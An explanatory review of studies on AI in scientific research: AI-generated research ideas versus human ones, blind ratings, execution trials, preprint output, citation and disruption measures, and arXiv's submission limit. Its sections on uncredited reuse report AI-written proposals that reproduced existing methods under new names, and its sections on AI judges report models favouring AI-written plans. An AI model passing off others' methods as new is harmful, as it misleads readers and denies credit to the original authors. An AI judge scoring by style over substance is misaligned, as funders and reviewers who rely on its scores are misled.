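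An AI agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced the competing ideas. For each topic, it looked up earlier papers, generated 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates, which left only about 200. It expanded these into full proposals and ranked them through pairwise comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from the AI.

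The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in three statistical tests. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, but the difference was not significant in every test. They scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

The researchers probably didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the researchers ranked their submitted ideas in about the top 43% of all the ideas they'd had. The AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts who compared proposals from similarly rated AI systems preferred the longer one 53% to 59% of the time, so length may have helped the AI ideas a little.

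Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues used half the reviews to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66% and 72% for reviews of finished papers at two large AI conferences.

### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers turn some of these ideas into finished projects. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the AI had written it. They carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending 103 hours each on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each submitted the code and a four-page paper, which four or five reviewers scored blind.

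| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance. It becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but provides only weak evidence that they were worse than the human ideas.

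Some of the fall may be due to chance, because these AI ideas started with an effectiveness score of 6.00, while the AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas started at 4.83, slightly below their average of 5.10. If we measure from those averages, the AI ideas still fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by about 0.3.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the difference, since reviewers found both kinds of project equally faithful to the original idea and gave their code the same average score. Some of the AI ideas were too ambitious. Six called for people to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One of these had excited its first reviewers because it would recruit native speakers of several languages. But the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues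 left those six out.

A better explanation is that people who read a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One early reviewer wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. After the experiments, reviewers could see the results. They complained that one AI method did little better than a basic prompt for empathy, and that others were expensive to run or had beaten only the simplest alternatives. High scores for a proposal were a poor guide to high scores after the experiments, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting as proposals tended to excite them less once tested.

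Carrying out an idea is a stronger test than rating it, because neither the author's writing nor the reviewers' taste can change how an experiment turns out. The test still wasn't perfect, since reviewers interpreted the results and a good idea can fail in its first hundred hours. It also covered only prompting methods, which are much quicker to try than an idea that requires sampling lakes every spring for several years.

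### Old methods under new names

An idea can also seem new because its readers don't recognise the source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for it. When the experts reported a clear case, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the researchers whose papers the AI seemed to have copied. For 12 of the documents (24%), those researchers confirmed that the AI had reproduced an existing method or taken a significant part of one without credit. The total was 18 (36%) when it included cases where the researchers couldn't be reached.

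The documents included four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and two of them were among the confirmed cases. One of the two was for a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answer. Its method matched the one in a 2023 paper step by step, but it used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how similar the model's answers are to one another. A search for the proposal's terms could easily miss that paper.

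The experts were looking for copying, which may have made them too suspicious. In four cases the original authors lowered the experts' similarity score by two or more points out of five, and the 24% already reflects those lower scores. More importantly, nobody searched human proposals for copying as thoroughly. People also reinvent old methods, so the study shows that AI ideas often reuse work without credit, but not that they do so more often than human ideas.

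Automatic checks were not much help in detecting copied proposals. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of existing papers as new proposals. When they showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o a disguised proposal next to its source, the models identified the copy 89% of the time. When the models had to find the source themselves with an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude and 69% for GPT-4o. The commercial checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 proposals they gave it.

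*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) compared seven automatic novelty checks and found that the ones that rejected the most unoriginal ideas also rejected the most ideas that human researchers later carried out. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that AI judges of novelty are brittle and warns against using them in place of peer review.

### Student teams with and without AI

Researchers more often develop an idea with a model than leave the whole job to it. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of collaboration with 35 teams of undergraduate and graduate students. Each team wrote a one-page proposal on an assigned question about NLP or machine learning, such as how to detect conflicting claims in biology papers. Eighteen teams worked with AI and 17 without it. A week later every team submitted a revised version, for a total of 70 proposals.

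Human reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Those written with AI scored 0.04 points higher overall, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.40. They did somewhat better on novelty and soundness and somewhat worse on feasibility, clarity and breadth of application, but chance could explain each of these differences.

Revision made a clearer difference, raising the overall score by 0.18 points (interval 0.07 to 0.30). Scores rose from 3.39 to 3.52 for teams with AI and from 3.29 to 3.53 for teams without it. The difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance.

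The comparison between the groups is much weaker evidence than the comparison between versions. The interval is consistent with an AI advantage of 0.40, more than twice the gain from revision. Teams with AI and teams without it also worked on different questions in 19 of the 20 cases, so one group may have had questions that were easier to write good proposals for. The comparison between versions avoids this problem because it compares each team with itself, on the same question.

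The proposals written with AI were about as good as the others, but they may have taken fewer people to write. The surveys identified 19 people from the 18 teams with AI and 31 from the 17 teams without it. Some students may not have answered, but if most teams with AI had only one human member, then one student with AI did about as well as two without it. That would be a considerable gain in output per person.

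The surveys also asked students in the AI group what they expected of AI beforehand and what they thought of it afterwards. On five-point scales, their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 3.25 to 3.57, while their average rating of how much it sped up their work fell from 3.53 to 3.21. They also reported spending less effort correcting its output than they had expected. At most 19 people gave ratings, some of them in only one of the surveys, and nobody timed the work. Still, the results suggest that researchers may value AI for reasons other than saving time.

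AI might help most during revision, by finding faults in a draft. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials at two 2026 conferences in which authors received AI feedback on their papers. Of those who wrote theory papers, 35.4% reported that the feedback had revealed gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These are self-reports about finished papers, not proposals, but reporting the time a fix took is more specific than reporting a general feeling that the feedback helped.

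### AI judges that prefer AI-assisted work

Chen and colleagues also had language models score the student proposals. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, came closest to the human scores, but it gave higher scores to the teams that had used AI. Averaged over all six ratings, it gave their proposals 3.90 and the others 3.76, while the human reviewers gave both groups 3.61. GPT-4.1 and the reviewers differed most on how broadly an idea would apply. On this rating, GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others, while the reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower.

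If a funder had passed every proposal that GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4, it would have passed 34 of the 36 AI-assisted proposals and 26 of the 34 written without AI. Using the human scores instead, it would have passed 10 of the AI-assisted proposals and 7 of the others.

The difference between GPT-4.1's preference and the human reviewers' is, on its own, fairly weak evidence of bias. It narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even though the test counted each team's two versions as separate proposals.

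Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, found a much larger gap. They took eight real research projects, each with a goal that an expert had set. For each one, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four physicists and two newer AI models scored all 32 plans out of 5.

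| Reviewer | Human plans | AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four physicists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

Both AI reviewers also identified the source of every plan, while the physicists recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. But the AI reviewers probably didn't favour the AI plans just because they recognised them, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, favoured them too despite mistaking a third of them for human work. The models didn't favour their own company's writing either, because Claude and ChatGPT both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores. Their preference also differs from sycophancy, as the reviewers had no user to please.

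Nobody carried out these plans, so the AI reviewers could be right and the physicists wrong, but the scores on individual criteria make this less likely. The AI plans' lead was largest for clarity, where they scored close to the maximum, and for listing tools and resources. It was little more than half as large for whether the methods suited the goal and whether the timetable was realistic, which depend most on knowing physics. The AI reviewers therefore seem to have rewarded a tidy style that the AI plans shared. If Ines wrote her proposal with one model and had another check it, she might get a high score partly for its style.

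Other studies are more favourable to AI judges. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and the correlation between their scores was 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. But AI systems had written all 50 proposals, so this test couldn't show whether the AI judges prefer AI work to human work. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found AI scores slightly less accurate than those of individual human reviewers, with large differences between models and prompts.

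### Proposals from newer and specially trained models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so its failures may be weak evidence about current ones. The physicists' scores suggest that mid-2025 models could plan a project about as well as a junior researcher if an expert supplied the idea, though the human plans scored higher in five of the eight projects, usually where the researcher had written a detailed, specialised plan.

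Special training may also help. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, to write proposals that anticipate later research. Experts compared 60 of them with proposals based on published papers about the same questions. They preferred the AI proposal 25 times and the human-derived one 25 times, and called the other ten ties. The three experts who judged each pair rarely all agreed, so the even split may partly reflect how hard the proposals were to tell apart.

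The broadest recent comparison, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. Six models received the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and proposed new research. Eleven reviewers scored 96 of the proposals and 96 real papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The proposals scored nearly as well as the papers on presentation (58 against 63) but much lower on how likely they seemed to succeed (50 against 71).

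One of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers for presentation and contribution and slightly higher for soundness, but lower for feasibility and likely success. These scores are rough because it contributed only about 16 of the proposals. The papers had an advantage because their authors had already done the work and could leave out ideas that failed. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the study provides little evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can propose.

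Zhong and colleagues also compared the proposals with papers that researchers later published. The AI proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers but rarely solved them the same way. For example, one human paper adapted a model to a changing environment by training a small part added to the network, while an AI proposal for the same problem left the network unchanged and had it look up stored observations.

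Reviewers gave proposals that resembled no 2026 paper an average of 47 for likely success, compared with 54 for those that did resemble one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. That conclusion needs some caution, since reviewers were again predicting success from a page of text, which Si and colleagues had found to be a poor guide.

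### A research sprint that ran short of reviewing time

A team also needs time to read what its AI tools produce. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) describes a session in which three teams of four AI researchers at Microsoft had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. The teams could use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, and an observer sat with each team.

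Sankaran and Banerjee think two things went wrong. The tools produced text faster than the teams could check it, and two of the teams later admitted, in the same words, that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". The researchers also worked in private conversations with AI, so their teammates couldn't see how they had reached a result. One team couldn't follow a summary that Claude had written for one of its members because it was full of unexplained acronyms. Another team decided to design its experiment without AI.

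The observers logged 33 AI contributions. They recorded one as accepted and five as modified, and noted no decision on the other 27. This could mean that the teams never evaluated much of the output, but the observers may also have been too busy to note every decision, or unable to see decisions that people made alone.

The paper's subtitle, "The AI worked. The research didn't", is stronger than the evidence supports. No team worked without AI, so the hurry alone could have caused both problems, and nobody scored the quality of the results. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge this and offer the session as a source of hypotheses.

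The larger experiments cited suggest that how people use AI together matters. At the clothing retailer Gap, pairs of employees who discussed a task and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale, although uneven dropout makes the cause uncertain. At Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it.

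During the sprint, an automated system also received the research problem and wrote a complete paper without human help. Nobody reviewed that paper during the session either.

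## What published papers show about output, quality and novelty

Published papers run into the millions, so they can show whether AI has changed science on a large scale, while studies of research proposals can compare only a few dozen ideas at a time. But anyone who studies these papers has to guess from the text which authors used AI. Those authors also chose to use it, so they might have published more anyway.

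### How much more AI-assisted authors posted

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million were on arXiv, an online archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science. 221,000 were on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 676,000 were on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

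They identified AI users by comparing word frequencies:

1. They counted the words in abstracts from before 2023, when hardly anyone wrote with a chatbot.
2. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and counted the words again.
3. They estimated how closely each later abstract resembled the rewritten ones.
4. When an author's abstract first passed a set threshold, they counted that author as an AI user from then on.

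They then compared each AI user's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who never passed the threshold. They left out the core subfields of AI research, which were growing quickly for other reasons.

AI use was associated with 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. At the arXiv rate, someone who would otherwise post three preprints a year would post about four. The researchers found an increase with every threshold and detection method they used, though its size varied with both.

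The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, at 43.0% on arXiv, 88.9% on SSRN and 89.3% on bioRxiv. Among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names are only a rough guide to native language, but the pattern fits the idea that AI makes it easier to write in a second language. If so, some of the extra papers probably report real results that researchers would otherwise have written up later, when they had time to do so in English.

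AI may not have caused the whole increase. Suppose Ines finishes three years of sampling in 2023, has four papers to write and starts using a chatbot to help. She would have posted more papers that year anyway, but the study would attribute the increase to the chatbot. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also can't tell which co-author used AI. Their method misses people who heavily edit a model's text and puts them in the comparison group, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

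A count of preprints also can't distinguish a researcher who discovers more from one who spreads the same findings over more papers.

### When complex prose stopped being a good sign

To study quality, Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract with a readability formula based on sentence and word length. By this measure, "sediment-derived phosphorus mobilisation facilitates algal proliferation" is more complex than "phosphorus from the mud feeds the algae", though the two mean much the same. The researchers then checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

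More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal occurred for long words, certain elaborate clauses and promotional language.

Dense, precise prose used to be some evidence of a careful author. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Such prose may also show that an author left much of the text to the model, since careful authors, who probably do better research, might shorten the model's sentences. Either way, editors can no longer treat complex prose as a sign of careful work. But the finding compares AI-assisted papers with one another, so it doesn't show that they are worse on average than papers written without AI.

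Publication is an imperfect measure of quality. The oldest of these preprints had about 18 months to get through peer review, and the newest had a few weeks. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month and the field, but a good paper can still take longer than a mediocre one if its authors try a demanding journal first. Reviewers may also reject a paper because its prose sounds like a chatbot's, so the lower publication rate may partly reflect their taste.

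The researchers repeated the analysis with 28,000 reviews of the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and found the same reversal. This largely solves the problem of timing, because the reviewers scored every submission, whether or not it was accepted, but it doesn't solve the problem of taste. Reviewers also don't usually test whether a result is true. For example, a reviewer of Ines's paper would read her argument about phosphorus but wouldn't sample the lake.

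### Younger and less famous references

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that AI search broadens what researchers read. Models trained on the existing literature might instead have narrowed it by repeatedly recommending the most famous papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Using records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, the researchers compared people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after that date. Bing users began to open books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the documents they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations.

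Individual researchers didn't choose when Bing added its chatbot, so this comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing researchers who chose to write with AI with those who didn't. But people who wanted to try the chatbot may have switched from Google to Bing, and they may already have had wider interests.

Authors' reference lists changed in the same direction. After they began using AI, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the difference was not significant on SSRN. The works they cited were about four and a half months younger and had 2.34% less citation impact. These changes are small, but they are some evidence against the fear that AI leads everyone to cite the same classics.

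The study's citations don't show that the authors had read what they cited. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the study's co-author Mathijs de Vaan said that the team evaluated only citations it could confirm as real and was studying AI-invented ones separately.

All these preprints date from before July 2024, so the results concern GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other early chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues expect later models to have larger effects.

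### Scientists who use AI methods

The best-known figures on AI and scientific careers come from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a study of 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 that Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. The AI use they measured was quite different from writing with a chatbot. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

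"AI" here means any method from machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. The papers came from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few. This classification could therefore include a 1995 geology paper that used either method, and might miss a 2024 biology paper drafted entirely by ChatGPT.

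Part of the difference in output could arise even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published a paper that uses AI, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. Suppose 900 scientists write three papers each, another 100 write thirty each, and every paper has the same 0.75% chance of using AI. About 20 people from each group would then count as AI users. These AI users would average 16.5 papers, about three times the average of 5.2 for everyone else.

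Hao and colleagues looked for selection effects. The advantage remained when they compared scientists in similar early-career positions, and when they included only researchers who published steadily over many years. They take this as evidence that AI contributes to the advantage, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Two scientists with equally good starts can still diverge if one later joins a wealthy laboratory with large datasets, skilled programmers and many papers in progress.

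The earlier promotions may have a similar explanation. The study treats a paper's last author as its leader, and teams on AI papers had 1.33 fewer members on average, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists. In a smaller team, each member has a better chance of being listed last.

Citations are easier to compare because they belong to individual papers. AI papers received 98.7% more citations a year than other papers. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports that physics researchers who used AI received an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who didn't. This shows that other scientists paid attention to the work, though they may have cited it for a discovery or for a program they could reuse.

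### A narrower spread of topics

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers, as a group, covered a narrower range of subjects. They used a language model to convert each paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. It was shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

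The paper describes this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. The measurement compares AI papers with other papers, not a field before and after it took up AI. Papers that share any method probably lie closer together, because their abstracts share vocabulary. One could test whether the effect is specific to AI by repeating the measurement for papers that all use electron microscopes.

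However, AI might plausibly narrow research by drawing scientists toward topics with plenty of data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most on such topics, while a topic's popularity, early impact and funding priority made almost no difference. More ecologists may therefore study satellite photographs of blooms and fewer may study the lake bed. Messeri and Crockett warned that scientists might not notice this kind of narrowing.

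The study's other sign of narrowing is that papers citing the same AI paper seldom cite one another. Its measure of follow-on engagement is

EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of papers that cite the original, and k is the number of citations among them. If five papers cite Ines's paper, there could be up to ten citations among them. If three of those ten exist, engagement is 30%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, which would reduce 30% to about 23%.

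Hao and colleagues interpret this as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem unaware of each other. But they also found that papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper. A lake ecologist and a cancer researcher who borrow a method from the same AI paper have no reason to cite each other.

As evidence of duplicated work, they report that the closest pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were 76.5% closer together than the closest pairs that did. This comparison is weak because their sample had about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger sample will usually be closer.

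### The disruption index

Citation studies also try to measure whether a paper changes the direction of its field. The most common measure is the disruption index:

D = (ni − nj) / (ni + nj + nk)

It sorts later papers into three groups:

- ni is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- nj is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- nk is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

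The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that a paper has replaced earlier work, because people who cite it no longer cite what came before. A negative score suggests that the paper builds on earlier work, because people cite the two together. Researchers often count only citations from the first five years after publication, as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) does.

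Suppose six later papers cite Ines's lake paper and none of its references, three cite both, and eleven cite only the references. The paper's score is (6 − 3) / (6 + 3 + 11) = 0.15.

The score depends heavily on what she chose to cite. Suppose one of her references is a classic study of phosphorus, and it is the only one of her references cited by the three papers in the middle group and ten of the last eleven. If she had left it out, ni would be 9, nj 0 and nk 1, and her score would be 0.9. Her research would be the same, but her paper would be slightly worse because it failed to credit an important predecessor.

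Reference lists also change over time. *More of the same?* (2026) cites *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. When papers have more references, later papers are more likely to cite at least one of them, which raises nj and nk. Disruption scores can then fall from decade to decade even if scientists make as many breakthroughs as before.

Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, propose testing these indices on papers that independent evidence has shown to be highly disruptive. A good index should pick those papers out of a large pool, and do it better than a simple citation count. It should also distinguish original research from review articles, stay stable over time, and be unaffected by irrelevant features such as the length of the reference list. Zhou and colleagues found that several widely studied indices had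 substantial limitations.

### Novel papers in a narrower field

Chen, Ho and colleagues, in *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, reach a more favourable conclusion about AI than Hao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues, who ran the study of student proposals, report that the paper's April 2026 revision found AI use was associated with higher novelty and disruption on average, though the results varied by field and kind of AI tool.

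The comparison, described in an earlier version of the paper, used keywords to find AI papers among 93 million publications from 2000 to 2021. It counted a paper as novel if it cited an unusual combination of earlier work. The typical AI paper scored 0.69 standard deviations higher for novelty and 0.40 higher for disruption than the typical paper without AI. But at the 90th percentile of disruption in their field, AI papers had no advantage.

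The European Commission's *Artificial intelligence in science* (2025), which covers 80 fields from 2000 to 2022, also concludes that AI generally enhances scientific creativity.

These findings are compatible with the narrower spread that Hao and colleagues measured. Suppose a thousand ecologists each combine lake biology with neural networks. Each paper may count as novel because it cites an unusual mixture of biology and computer science. But if they all apply the same kind of network to the same satellite photographs, the papers as a group will cover a narrow range of topics. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, generative AI similarly made individual people's work more creative but the work as a group less diverse.

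The interpretations are harder to reconcile. Chen, Ho and colleagues describe AI as a catalyst for creativity, while Hao and colleagues think it mostly automates established fields. Neither study can settle this. An ecologist who uses a neural network has to cite some computer science, which can by itself make a reference list unusual, even if the network reveals nothing about ecology.

Longer reference lists may also have contributed to the disruption result. In the earlier version, AI papers had many more references, including about twice as many from their own field. This would raise nk, the number of papers that cite only the references, and so pull scores towards zero. If the typical paper scores slightly below zero, its score would rise, while a high score would fall. This could help explain why AI papers did better in the middle of the range but not at the top. However, longer reference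 lists would also raise nj, which lowers scores.

### Disruption after ChatGPT

The data in that earlier version ended before ChatGPT existed. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, looked at about two million biomedical and other papers from 2021 to 2024. They estimated how much of each paper's text resembled a language model's writing, then compared papers by the same author in the same field, so any difference can't be explained by AI users being more original to begin with.

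In 2021, an author's papers with more AI-like text tended to be less disruptive. In 2022 the relationship was close to zero, and in 2023 and 2024 it was positive. The timing suggests that the spread of chatbots contributed to the change. Yan and Ni caution that they measured a change in citation patterns rather than in creativity or scientific value, and that changes in journals or research topics could also have contributed.

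The effect was also small. Yan and Ni used a simpler index without nk, which would give Ines's paper (6 − 3) / (6 + 3), or 0.33. Their estimate implies that if the share of AI-like text in an author's work rose by ten percentage points, the index would rise by about 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Differences in reference lists could explain part of this. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cite newer and less-cited work. If few people know a reference, later papers are less likely to cite it alongside the paper that cited it. That lowers nj and raises the index, even if the research is no different.

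Yan and Ni also measured how many fields a paper's references came from. Papers with more AI-like text cited work from more fields throughout the period, but by 2024 the difference was only about a third as large as in 2021. This is consistent with the wider reading that Kusumegi and colleagues found, because an author can cite newer papers, lesser-known papers and more books without leaving her own field.

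### Few breaks in the trend after 2022

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for changes in long-running trends soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which one might expect if chatbots had transformed research. They examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each measure, they fitted a straight line whose slope could change in 2022, and tested whether the change was larger than chance would explain.

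They found that, of 14,484 common words, 796 became much more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "emphasize", and 199 became less frequent, including "good" and "happen". Another 71 rose and then fell. "Delve", which became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. A detector that learned its word frequencies from GPT-3.5, like Kusumegi and colleagues' detector, may therefore miss many papers written with later models.

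Most other trends continued. The variety of words in a typical passage showed no significant break in any of the five disciplines, and the density of scientific terms kept rising in all of them. Computer-science papers were already converging on a standard layout, and the share with eight or more of the usual sections rose from 5% to 30% over the decade, with no sudden change when chatbots arrived.

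Bekkerman and colleagues also measured how much the scientific terms in two randomly chosen papers differed. The difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer-science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, as researchers concentrated on deep learning, and the trend slowed slightly after 2022. Health and life-science papers appeared to grow alike much faster after 2022, mostly because of standard text about licences, data and authors' roles. The change largely disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases. They attribute the small remaining decline in difference to phrases they missed, which is plausible but unproven.

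So far, there is little sign that chatbots have narrowed whole disciplines. This is compatible with a narrower range of topics among papers that use AI methods, because those made up such a small share of the papers Hao and colleagues studied.

However, the test could easily miss real changes. It used eleven yearly figures per discipline, only three of them from after 2022. Life-science papers, for example, grew by about 230 words a year before the break and 539 a year after it, yet the test found no significant change. Averaging over all papers also dilutes any effect on the authors who used AI most.

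Some trends changed significantly. Reference lists in health papers had been growing by about 0.9 references a year, then grew by 2.6, perhaps because authors were using AI to search the literature. Computer-science teams in Asia also began to grow faster.

The title's claim is broader than these measures can support. A paper that explains algal blooms correctly can have the same length, vocabulary and number of references as one that gets them wrong. Bekkerman and colleagues' results are good evidence that scientific writing has changed less than the attention given to "delve" might suggest, but they provide little evidence on whether scientists are discovering more.

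### arXiv's limit on submissions

The break in output was much clearer. Added together, Bekkerman and colleagues' regional estimates for computer science, mathematics and physics show the yearly number of arXiv papers rising by about 5,250 each year before the 2022 break and by about 17,400 each year after it. Computer science accounts for three quarters of the later figure. Some of that growth must reflect AI's popularity as a research subject, which is why Kusumegi and colleagues left the main AI subfields out of their study.

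In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit mainly affects people who post far more papers than most researchers could write without AI, though a team of five could still post ten a month if its members took turns submitting.

A limit on how many papers a researcher can post applies equally to careful and careless ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publishing has always relied on authors to check their own work before reviewers do, and that this first check disappears when people produce more than they can read. A limit may restore a little of that checking, because someone who has five AI-written drafts and can post only two has a reason to read all five and decide which are worth posting. Without a limit, it may be easier to start a sixth draft than to improve the others.

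## What scientists do with the time AI saves

Ines thinks AI saved her three months on the lake paper. She could spend them on another spring of sampling, which would make the paper more convincing, or start the next paper. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) model this choice mathematically in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*. They assume that AI costs almost nothing and makes no errors, so any problems in the model come from the time saved, not from bad answers. Even with this ideal AI, researchers in the model often have a reason to make each paper less thorough.

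### When to stop improving a paper

The model borrows from studies of how animals look for food. A bird that picks berries from one bush finds them more and more slowly, and at some point it does better to fly to another. The closer the next bush is, the sooner it should leave. A researcher moves between projects in much the same way, and each project has up to three stages:

1. Discovery takes time s. The researcher forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and looks at the early data. She then knows v, the most the project could be worth, and either abandons it or develops it.
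2. Required work takes time a. She draws the figures, formats the paper and submits it. Without this work she gets nothing.
3. Discretionary work takes time b. She runs follow-up experiments, tests whether the result survives other statistical choices, or rules out other explanations.

Thoroughness is the share of v that she actually obtains. We can write it as z(b), because it depends on the discretionary work. It rises towards 1, and each extra week adds less than the week before. Her long-run rate of return, λ, is her average benefit per project divided by her average time per project:

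λ = average of v × z(b) / (s + average of (a + b))

An abandoned project adds zero to both averages but still costs her the discovery time.

A week of her time normally earns λ, so she gives up λ by spending another week on the same paper. She should stop improving a paper once another week would add less than λ. She should develop a project at all only if its benefit, v × z(b), is more than λ × (a + b), which is what she could earn elsewhere in the same time.

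AI that shortens any stage raises λ, but the effect on a researcher's choices depends on which stage it shortens. If discovery gets faster, she can replace a mediocre project sooner, so she becomes choosier about what to develop. She also develops each paper less thoroughly, because her time is worth more elsewhere.

If the required work gets faster, her time is again better spent on things other than polishing, so her papers are less thorough. But she also becomes less selective about projects, because a weak one now takes less time to publish. Duede and colleagues prove that for a borderline project, this time saving always outweighs the rise in λ.

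Faster discretionary work makes a scientist's papers more thorough, because each week spent improving them achieves more, and this outweighs the rise in λ. She may become more or less choosy, depending on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

A researcher can become more or less choosy about projects. Suppose half of Ines's projects turn out to be worth 10 units and half 4, and she always does the same amount of discretionary work. If she drops the weak projects, she needs an average of two rounds of discovery per paper.

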